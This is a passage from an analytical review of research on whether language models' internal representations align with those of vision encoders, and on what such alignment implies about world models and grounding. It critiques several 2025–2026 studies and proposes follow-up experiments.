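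Braun, Grant and Saxe proved in 2025 that, for a simple class of networks, similarity of representation and similarity of behaviour can be completely independent. Experiments are needed to determine how closely the two are related in trained language models.

### Answering questions about an image from its caption

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested whether a visual cue improves a model's answers as well as its alignment. They used MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, but left out questions about reading text in an image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, a model that can process images, captioned each image, and Qwen3-14B answered the questions from the captions alone.

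Qwen3-14B answered 1,512 of 2,334 questions correctly (64.78%) when the prompt was to answer "by using the CAPTION". It answered 1,567 correctly (67.14%) when the prompt was to answer by imagining what it looks like to see the caption.

A gain of 55 questions is small enough for sampling error to matter. If the two results came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from −0.4 to 5.1 points. But both prompts had the same questions, so the uncertainty depends on how many answers changed. Let b be the number of questions that only the visual prompt got right, and c the number that only the other prompt got right. The gain in standard errors is then about

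z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 55/√(b + c).

This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, if fewer than about 790 questions, or a third of the total, changed between right and wrong. If a fifth of the total changed, z would be about 2.5. Wang and colleagues call the gain significant, which is plausible, but they do not report b and c.

They found no improvement on calculation or translation, and concluded that the cue helps when a question requires reasoning about how something looks. But MME has only 40 questions in each of these categories. A gain of 2.4 points would be about one extra correct answer, so the test could not have detected it.

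The published example suggests another reason for the overall gain. The caption describes people skating on a frozen river, with horse-drawn carriages and a cloudy sky, and the question is whether the artwork is a painting. When told to use the caption, Qwen3 reasoned that the caption never mentions a painting and answered no. When told to imagine seeing the scene, it recalled a winter landscape by the Dutch painter Hendrick Avercamp and correctly answered yes. It got the right answer by going beyond the caption and using knowledge of art history, which the instruction to use the caption may have discouraged. A fairer comparison would add a prompt that doesn't mention sight but allows the model to draw on anything the caption suggests.

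The test therefore gives some evidence that the visual prompt improves answers, but it doesn't show that alignment caused the improvement. Wang and colleagues did not measure alignment on the MME captions or change anything inside the model. The prompt could have improved the written reasoning, and that reasoning could have raised both accuracy and alignment.

### Similar representations and different answers

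If shared structure determined how models reason, models with similar representations should tend to give the same answers. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by comparing 16 language models with one another, not with encoders. They used 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and took the hidden state of each problem's last token. The main comparison covered 14 of the models.

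The models' representations were more alike on the problems they tended to get wrong. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Pairs of models also had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where they agreed (0.906).

These scores use CKA without debiasing. There were 201 hard problems, and by the approximation of Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, two tables of random numbers with 201 rows and 2,048 columns would score 0.91. Scores for real representations should be less inflated, but small differences between such high scores are hard to interpret, especially when the groups of problems differ in size. The overlap in nearest neighbours is better evidence, and it was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. In mathematics, though, CKA was higher on the easy problems,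 so the pattern is not general.

Models with random weights shared more neighbours with one another (0.592) than trained models did (0.435), although untrained models can solve the problems only by luck. Similar inputs and network designs can therefore produce similar representations without any shared ability to solve the problems.

Usama and Chang also tested directly whether the models used shared information. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from a model's hidden states whether the model would answer correctly. The probe was right 66% of the time when applied to a different model. Removing the directions that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a broader test on the easier problems.

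They conclude that the models share information about correctness but barely use it. The evidence is thin because the probe had found little shared information to remove. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. A model also has no obvious need for this information, since a probe could predict success from signs that a question is difficult, and removing those signs need not change the answer. The result doesn't show whether models use the kind of information they share with a vision encoder, such as what an object looks like.

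### When similarity partly predicts behaviour

A small artificial world allows a cleaner test because the researcher knows what structure the model should learn. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received code names for the cities and the answers to the questions, but never the cities' coordinates.

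The networks developed internal maps from which a probe could recover the coordinates. These maps were essentially fixed after the first 15% of training, but accuracy kept rising, so the networks were evidently still learning to use maps that a probe could already detect.

Networks that learned different tasks arranged the cities differently, and the distance task gave the least typical arrangement. Park next trained one network on all seven tasks, then trained it further on a single task that included 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. Learning about Atlantis through the angle task helped the network with the other tasks too, but learning through the distance task did not.

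CKA partly predicted where this transfer would occur, so the score carries some information about behaviour. When two networks, each trained on a single task, had similar representations, learning about Atlantis through one task tended to help more with the other. But the relation was weak, and Park describes it as correlational and does not claim that raising CKA would improve transfer.

The distance task also did harm when he combined it with a second task. Networks that learned about Atlantis from both often did worse than networks that learned from the better one alone. The probe's errors in locating Atlantis were nearly ten times as large when the distance task was included. A network that had learned about Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as other cities, so its position in the ocean did not cause the errors. A network can thus have a clear map of the old cities and still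 store new ones in a way that it cannot use for other tasks.

### Training a language model to agree with a vision model

Raising alignment deliberately and then measuring performance is a more direct approach. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Helps Reasoning in Language Models*, added an alignment term to the usual training objective:

loss = L_text + λ(1 − S)

Here L_text is the model's error in predicting text, S is its alignment with a fixed vision model on a batch of images and captions, and λ sets how much alignment counts. The language model never receives an image.

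They first trained GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch. With CKA as the alignment measure, its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose by 1.2 points, and its accuracy on one of them, COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects, rose by 4.33 points. They then applied the method while training seven existing models further, and tested each on six benchmarks. The version with CKA beat ordinary training in 37 of the 42 comparisons, and the average gain over all 42 was about 0.5 points. The largest gain from any version of the method was on arithmetic word problems, where Llama-3-8B rose from 41.55% to 44.20%. A version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.9 points on a test of common sense.

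Most of these differences are so small that each could be noise, but their consistency suggests a real benefit. Aligning the language model with an untrained vision model helped less, so the benefit depends on what the vision model has learned and not merely on adding a second objective.

Gan and colleagues also found that alignment and accuracy rose together during GPT-2's training, with correlations above 0.95. This adds little evidence that the model uses the structure, because both would probably rise with training even if neither affected the other.

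This is the best evidence that moving a language model's representations towards those of a vision model can improve the language model's answers. But the method changes the weights, so training can adapt the later layers to the new structure over many steps. When text added to the context raises alignment, the later layers are unchanged and may not use the new structure.

### Structure that the model fails to use

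Visual structure should help a model count shapes. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, gave language models short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and asked how many of each the picture would contain. The programs list the edges by their coordinates in random order, so the model must work out which edges belong to the same shape. The same question is easy for a vision-language model that receives the finished picture.

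The researchers trained linear maps to match the hidden states for each program with DINOv2's vector for the picture. With maps from the middle layers, they could identify the right picture more often than chance, and more often than with maps trained on an untrained language model, so some visual structure was detectable. Yet the models' answers were far less accurate when based on the program than when based on the picture. Models also trained on images did no better with the programs than their text-only counterparts.

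The structure that the maps detected may have been too crude for counting, so this result doesn't prove that the models ignored usable structure. A follow-up experiment suggests that richer structure would have helped. Singh and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce, from the program alone, the hidden states that the original produced from the picture. This training included no counting questions, but the copy became better at counting from programs. It improved even on pictures with up to eight shapes, although its training pictures had at most four. As in Gan and colleagues' study, the improvement required a change in the weights.

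Another line of work is closer to context-induced alignment, because the structure comes from the context while the weights stay fixed. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave language models long sequences of unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math". Each word could be followed only by its neighbours on a hidden grid. As the sequence went on, the models' representations of the words shifted to match the grid's layout.

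Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models could then use the grid in a new task. The models struggled, and the researchers call the structure "largely inert". The structure was also weaker in the new task's examples than in the original sequence, so the models may have struggled partly because it had faded before they had to use it. Context can therefore make a model's representations match a hidden structure without guaranteeing that the model can apply it.

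### Changing the hidden states and checking the answers

To show that a model uses a structure, researchers need to change that structure inside the model and observe a predicted change in its answers. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) gives an example from four vision-language models, in which probes could decode the colour and shape of a diagram's nodes from certain hidden states. Replacing those states with an average over the whole dataset made the models worse at answering questions about colour and shape, which is evidence that they had been using that information.

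*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the question about text. It tested models trained on both images and text, but gave them only text as input. For each model, the researchers computed a unit vector v along the line between the average text vector and the average image vector, much like the axis between the SEE and HEAR averages. They then removed some or all of the component of each hidden state h along v, using h − α(h · v)v, where α = 1 removes all of it.

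In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 points (69 fewer correct answers out of 250) on a task that involves following written navigation instructions and deciding where they lead. Accuracy on true-or-false logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of the random directions tested had a comparable effect, so the model appears to use this direction, or something that overlaps with it, when it reasons about space.

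Some models trained only on text showed a similar effect. Removing the direction from the text-only versions of the Qwen models hurt performance on spatial tasks by 18.5 to about 34 points more than on symbolic ones. But in LLaMA-7B, which matches Chameleon's design, removing Chameleon's direction lowered accuracy on the directions task by only 2 points.

However, the direction v that Zhang and colleagues removed separates text from images, whereas an alignment score depends on how captions differ from one another. If every caption had the same position along v, removing v would not change the distances between captions, so CKA would not change either. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's answers without contributing to its alignment with an encoder.

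As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study that makes this kind of test for context-induced alignment. One could start with the texts that Qwen3 writes after the SEE prompt, and use half the captions to find the directions in its hidden states that best predict DINOv2's vectors. If B is a matrix whose columns are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, the change

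h → h − BBᵀh

removes them while the words stay the same. On the other half of the captions, alignment should fall. If the model uses the aligned structure, it should also get worse at questions about appearance, but not at questions about, say, which country a dish comes from. Removing random directions that account for as much of the variation should do less harm.

Swapping information would be a stricter test than removing it. One could replace the fried rice's position along these directions with that of the spaghetti, then ask the model whether the dish comes wrapped in something yellow. If the answer changed from yes to no, general damage to the model would be an unlikely explanation. If the answer stayed yes, the result would be harder to interpret, because the word "omelette" would still be in the context and later layers could recover the answer from it.

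## What the findings imply about world models

Researchers use the term *world model* in at least two senses. In the weak sense, a system has a world model if relations among its internal states match relations among things in the world. In the strong sense, the system must also use that structure to predict what will happen, including the effects of possible actions.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, use the strong sense. They describe the world by a rule T that takes a state s and an action a and gives the next state. If f(s) is a system's internal state when the world is in state s, a strong world model needs an internal operation g such that

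g(f(s), a) ≈ f(T(s, a)).

In a system with a strong world model, predicting the effect of a change gives about the same representation as letting the change happen and representing the outcome. A weak world model represents an omelette stuffed with fried rice as similar to other dishes, while a strong one can also predict that cutting the omelette open with a knife will spill rice onto the plate.

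### The argument

The argument from context-induced alignment to world models has four premises:

1. The encoder's kernel reflects real structure in its domain.
2. A language model's kernel comes closer to the encoder's when the context describes the item.
3. This rise is not an artefact of the measure or of the added words alone.
4. A system with such structure has a world model.

The conclusion is that the language model has a world model and that a fuller context brings it out. Parts of this argument appear in the literature. Wang and colleagues write that a sensory encoder reflects "the true sensory structure" because it learned from sensory data. Li and colleagues (2023) conclude that the match between vision and language models strongly suggests "internal world models".

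The first two premises leave a gap, because likeness does not automatically carry over. A language model can resemble an encoder, and the encoder can resemble the world, without the language model resembling the world. CKA makes the gap measurable. Let a be the CKA between the encoder's kernel and a kernel that describes the world correctly, and let b be the CKA between the encoder and the language model. Since CKA is the cosine of an angle, the CKA between the language model and the world is at least

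ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Qwen3-14B reached b = 0.41 with DINOv2 after writing about the WIT captions. If DINOv2 matched the world at a = 0.9, the minimum match between Qwen3-14B and the world would be −0.03. It would be positive only if a exceeded 0.91.

This worst case would require everything the language model shares with DINOv2 to come from features of DINOv2 that do not reflect the world. The language model is unlikely to share some of these features, such as lens blur, which captions seldom mention, but it could share others, such as habits in what people photograph and write about. The argument therefore depends on what an image encoder's kernel contains.

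### Photographs and the things in them

DINOv2 learned from photographs, and people chose what to photograph, from which angle, and which pictures to keep. The similarities between its representations of images may reflect those choices as well as the objects. In an example from Koepke and colleagues that starts with a picture of a car, the vision model may search a large gallery and retrieve a car in the same pose, while the language model retrieves a caption about the same model of car. The shared pose is a real relation between the two pictures, but it depends on where the photographer stood.

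Human choices also shape models trained without labels. Li and colleagues consider MAE their strongest case, because it learned only by filling in hidden parts of pictures. With OPT-30B, the map from MAE's vectors placed about 55% of concepts within 100 words of the right one. But MAE's training pictures came from ImageNet, which people had assembled to illustrate 1,000 named categories, so the names determined which pictures MAE was trained on even though they weren't part of its training data.

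There is good evidence that image encoders capture more than the conventions of photography. Li, Ma and colleagues kept several image encoders fixed and, for each one, trained a separate network, the *predictor*, to forecast the encoder's next output from its recent outputs and an action. They used each predictor to plan actions in simulated environments. With the small version of DINOv2, planning succeeded 90% of the time on a task that required pushing an object into place. DINOv2 had not been trained on this task, and planning would have been very hard if its output did not track where the object was.

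However, the predictor used a separate vector for each patch of the image, while alignment studies usually reduce an image to one vector. A single vector may record that the picture shows a block on a table but lose the block's exact position. We can therefore reasonably accept that DINOv2's kernel reflects some real structure, but not that it is the structure of the visible world.

There may be no single structure of relations among things for a language model to match. Two cars can be alike in shape, colour, maker, price or position on the road, and each kind of similarity gives a different kernel. A claim that a language model mirrors the relations among cars should specify which relations. Agreement with the image encoder DINOv2 supports such a claim mainly for relations that affect how things look.

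### Who matches the captions with the images

The experimenter knows which caption belongs to which image, but neither model receives this information. The pairing cannot create the agreement by itself, because researchers use it only to compare the structure of vectors that the models have already computed, and the agreement falls to chance when they shuffle the pairs.

The objection is more serious if the claim is that the model's words refer to things. An accurate map with no labels, of a city it doesn't identify, shows the right distances between points, but nothing on it connects a point to a particular street. Similarly, a language model whose vectors match the relations among dishes may have nothing that connects a vector to a particular dish, and the experimenter's pairs supply that connection.

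One reply is that the relations themselves could identify the pairs. Let K be the language model's kernel and L the encoder's. One could look for the matching p of captions to images that makes

Σᵢⱼ K(i, j) · L(p(i), p(j))

as large as possible, without any known pairs. If every item had a distinctive pattern of similarities and the two models agreed closely enough, the best matching would be the right one. For 1,024 items, though, the number of possible matchings has 2,640 digits, so a search can easily stop at a wrong one. Some structures also have no unique answer. If four items lie at the corners of a square, rotating the square leaves all the distances unchanged, so the distances cannot tell us which corner is which.

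Attempts to match images and words without known pairs have had limited success so far. The methods that Li and colleagues tried worked only when they started from a correct map with limited noise added. The researchers infer that a search with enough random starting points might succeed, but they did not demonstrate this. Koepke and colleagues note that later successes came from restricted collections such as CIFAR-100 and a 100-category part of ImageNet.

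Text that the model wrote itself helped the blind searches by Schnaus and colleagues only when the captions were short, so it does not remove the need for pairs in general.

The choice of collection matters as well as the pairing. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) reports an objection by Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher and one of Koepke's co-authors, that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design. A test on such pairs covers only things that people can both photograph and describe, so it cannot support conclusions about the feel of wet clay or a legal principle with no characteristic appearance.

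### Whose structure the words carry

Earlier experiments make it unlikely that the rise in alignment is purely an artefact of the score, and they suggest that the content of the added text causes much of the rise. This is a problem for the third premise, because people wrote either that content or the text from which a model learned to produce it. The beetle's hard shell is in the description because entomologists and other writers had described beetles. The structure that the score detects might therefore be that of human descriptions.

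People are a common source of bias in vision and language models, although Li and colleagues argue that the models learned from independent data, so "the only common source of bias is the world". People photograph weddings, dogs and famous buildings, and they write about the same things, often on the same web pages. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect broad agreement about categories from overlapping internet data. A better test would use an encoder trained on footage from cameras that nobody points, such as those that record passing wildlife. If added text raised agreement with that encoder too, shared human taste in subjects would be a weaker explanation.

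The structure can still reflect the world even though it comes from text that people wrote. People describe lemons as yellow because lemons are yellow, so a model that learns this from text has learned something about lemons. It is more useful to ask which distinctions text preserves than whether the structure is real.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, gives a mathematical answer for an ideal predictor. Suppose the world can be in various states, and each state gives its own probabilities for the next word after any given text. A model that represents two states in the same way must use one set of probabilities for both. This costs it nothing if the two states always lead to the same words. Otherwise, its average error rises by

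Σ_c P(c) · JS(c),

where P(c) is how often the text c occurs in training. JS(c), the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the next-word probabilities after c differ between the two merged states, weighted by how common each state is. This is the formula for a model that merges everything into one internal state, and in general one adds up the cost for each group of merged states.

Suppose that a lighthouse is equally likely to be red or white. After the words "the lighthouse is painted", the next word is the right colour with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. A model that merges the two states must give each colour a probability of 0.5, which increases its expected prediction loss by 0.53 bits each time the phrase occurs. If the phrase makes up one in a million of the texts the model continues, the average increase is about half a millionth of a bit, and a model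 with limited capacity may predict better overall by ignoring the difference. If no one ever writes about the colour, merging the states doesn't increase the loss.

The theory helps to explain why a language model might share broad categories with a vision model but not the look of each lighthouse. Far more sentences depend on whether something is a lighthouse than on its exact shade. Two states of the world that look different in photographs can also have the same description in text. Training on text therefore rewards a model for learning the structure of the world only as far as people write about it.

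Dalla Riva also argues that when the weights are fixed, learning from the context does not enlarge the set of world states a model can distinguish. If that applies to a prompt such as SEE, the prompt can bring out a distinction the weights already support but cannot create one. A human-written description, by contrast, adds new information about the item. He checked his formulas in small artificial settings and with a very small language model trained on translations of three books, so they are a guide to what training for prediction favors, but they don't measure what Qwen3 has learned.

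The third premise is partly right, because a model must have learned what "exoskeleton" goes with before the word can move its representation of a beetle towards those of other beetles. But nobody has yet shown that the rise in similarity to other encoders requires a richer internal structure than good word vectors would provide.

### From likeness to prediction

In the weak sense of "world model", the fourth premise is close to a definition, and critics are likely to object that its standard is too low. A table of word counts could also place captions about beetles near one another, and if that is enough for a world model, many simple programs have one. A defender can accept this and treat weak world models as a matter of degree. A language model would then have a better one than a table of word counts if the relations among its representations are more accurate, cover more of the world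 and extend to new descriptions.

A world model in the strong sense must predict the effects of actions, but a kernel records only how similar items are to each other. Similarity is symmetric, K(i, j) = K(j, i), so the kernel can't show that a cook can turn an egg into an omelette but can't turn it back. It also doesn't represent the action itself. Two systems could therefore have identical kernels even if one predicted that heat sets an egg and the other predicted that heat makes it liquid.

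The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues does take time into account, because the learner's kernel depends on which observations occur close together. An egg and an omelette would have similar representations if people often see one shortly after the other. But the kernel depends only on how often they occur together, so it leaves out which came first and what the cook did. The result is a statistical model of events, which contains more than a list of categories but doesn't capture the effects of actions.

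Li, Ma and colleagues showed that the structure needed for prediction can differ from that of a still-image encoder. They used mutual kNN to compare the hidden states of predictors built on several encoders, measuring each predictor's similarity to the one built on the small version of DINOv2. The table gives the share of planning attempts that succeeded in three simulated environments.

| Image encoder | Similarity of its predictor to the reference | Maze | Pushing | Wall |
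|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | Reference | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2, three larger sizes | Highest | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| SigLIP | Rose during training in most environments | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| MAE | Rose during training in most environments | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | Lowest | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Learning to predict produced a new arrangement of images. If the predictors had simply kept their encoders' arrangement, two predictors would have agreed about as much as their encoders did. Their agreement usually changed a good deal after the first round of training, most often downwards, and then often rose again by the tenth. Over the same period, the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders, and in two environments several became less like them. A language model could therefore match DINOv2's kernel perfectly and still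 lack the arrangement that these predictors used.

Greater similarity also did not reliably mean better planning. In the maze, the larger DINOv2 models had the predictors most like the reference but succeeded slightly less often than ResNet, whose predictor was least like it. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that similarity and planning ability are partly independent. The gap between ResNet and the other encoders, which have a different design, persisted with longer training.

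Zhu and colleagues found that agreement with a video encoder rose. This partly addresses the objection about still images, because a video encoder can represent movement. But representing past movement is different from predicting what an action would cause.

Li, Ma and colleagues joined layers from two predictors by training a small adapter between them while keeping the predictors fixed, and planning still worked for several pairs. One could adapt this test to language models by describing a maze in words, passing a language model's hidden states through a small adapter into a trained predictor, and measuring whether planning still worked well. If a fuller description or a SEE prompt improved planning, that would be evidence that the added structure was usable for prediction. Running the same test on an untrained language model with the same kind of adapter would show how much the adapter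 contributed. The predictor would still be making the predictions, so to show that the language model itself has a strong world model, one would also need to change its hidden states and find that its own predictions changed accordingly.

### Four positions

Phillip Isola, who co-wrote "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Two models trained on the same pictures might agree because both have learned the quirks of those pictures. A text model and an image model have fewer quirks in common, so their agreement is better evidence about the world behind the data.

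Huh and colleagues distinguish the claim that successful models all represent things in a similar way from the claim that this shared representation reflects reality. They compare the second claim to *convergent realism*, the view in the philosophy of science that successive theories approach the truth. Convergence alone would not establish the second claim, since models could converge on a shared mistake. Huh and colleagues also accept that different senses may limit convergence, because touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

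Koepke and colleagues draw on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A tick senses differences in temperature and a bat senses echoes, so their perceptual worlds may overlap only a little, even though they share an environment that neither fully perceives. Koepke and colleagues think that vision and language models differ in a similar way. The models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently, so an alignment score measures how well one model's representations can be translated into the other's, not how close both are to a common representation.

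This account fits the plateau in agreement as descriptions grow longer, which is hard to explain if missing information is the only obstacle. Efros illustrates the intuition behind it by noting that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Koepke and colleagues propose a further test, in which one system describes an image in words and another reconstructs the image from the description. If descriptions of under a thousand words regularly allowed faithful reconstructions, language would carry much more of the visual world than their account suggests.

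Isola and Efros disagree partly about what is worth explaining. Isola told Quanta Magazine that the goal of science is to find universals, so cases of convergence interest him more than exceptions. Efros thinks the differences between models reveal more. Both can accept that the models share broad categories, but they disagree about whether this is an early stage of full convergence. The current data do not settle that question.

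Emily Bender and Alexander Koller were more sceptical. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argue that a system trained only on text learns the form of language, meaning which words go with which, but cannot learn what the words are about. In one of their thought experiments, which Li and colleagues discuss, a system has a lot of English text and many unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two. It is then shown a photograph and asked, for example, how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller expect it to fail because it cannot learn from either the text or the photographs which word goes with which kind of thing.

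In this view, adding text to the context changes little. A description of a catcher's helmet and knee pads is more form, connected to the earlier form in familiar ways. Even a large rise in alignment would show only that the pattern of words resembles the pattern of pictures.

In the 2023 study, Anders Søgaard and his co-authors regard that resemblance as the weak point in the argument. If the two patterns are similar enough, a simple map between them would connect words to pictures. Li and colleagues argue that if such a map can be found with few or no word-picture pairs, Bender and Koller's thought experiment is misleading. They claim that training on text alone produces some degree of *referential semantics*, a link between words and things, as well as *inferential semantics*, the links among words.

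Their results weaken a strong version of the sceptical view that the structure of text should be unrelated to that of images. They do not solve the thought experiment, because the system in it has no known pairs, while their map needed some, and because the question about jumping dogs requires finer detail than their map usually captured. Context-induced alignment helps their case a little, because it shows that a single reading of a short caption can understate the resemblance. A system that found the map by itself and then answered such questions would be decisive evidence.

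### Human ratings of sight, smell and movement

All of these positions concern what text can convey, which researchers can test without an encoder by using human judgements. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 English words with those of four language models from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images.

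The ratings covered three groups of features. Non-sensorimotor features included how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is. Sensory features were how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. Motor features were how much people experience it through actions of the legs, arms, mouth, torso and head.

Ratings differ from person to person, so Xu and colleagues compared each model with individual people and used the agreement between one person and another as the standard. The table counts the features on which they found no evidence that a model fell short of it:

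| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor, out of 7 | Sensory, out of 6 | Motor, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models met the standard on 6 of 14 comparisons for non-sensorimotor features and on none of the 22 for sensory and motor features. GPT-3.5's pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the human averages, so it was not simply bad at rating words. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in text, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

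Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that correlate with vision in human ratings. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Visual training may have helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Its ratings of taste also came much closer to those of individual people, although pictures contain no tastes. Gemini had visual training and still fell short on every sensory feature. DeepSeek-V3, a text model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that a model can reach that level without training on images.

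Wang and colleagues reply that weak sensory representations in one setting do not rule out better ones in another. A direct question may not bring out what a model has learned about how things look or sound, and sensory prompts can bring out more. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that text contains no usable sensory structure.

The effect of sensory prompts does not yet explain the rating results from Xu and colleagues. Their questions already named the sense or the part of the body, so a mention of smelling or seeing was not enough to produce human-like ratings. The models' first replies included objections that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from what "you" experience to what "human beings" experience. The models then returned numbers for a whole list of words without writing about each one. Writing seems to be the step that matters, because sensory prompts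 raised alignment only when the model wrote a continuation, and the rating procedure left it out.

The two kinds of study also measure different things. A model could represent the smell of roses as closer to that of lilies than to that of petrol and still rate inaccurately how strongly people associate roses with smell. And Wang and colleagues tested only sight and sound. There is no comparable evidence that a prompt improves agreement about taste, smell, touch or movement, and movement is where the text-only models had some of their weakest results.

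A direct test would be to have a text-only model write 128 tokens about how each thing smells, or about the movements people make with it, before rating it. As a control, the same model would write equally long text about the thing's history. If only the text about smell or movement improved the ratings, some of the shortfall that Xu and colleagues found would come from how they asked. If ratings of movement stayed poor even after the model wrote about movement, that would support their view that text leaves out much of what people learn by acting.
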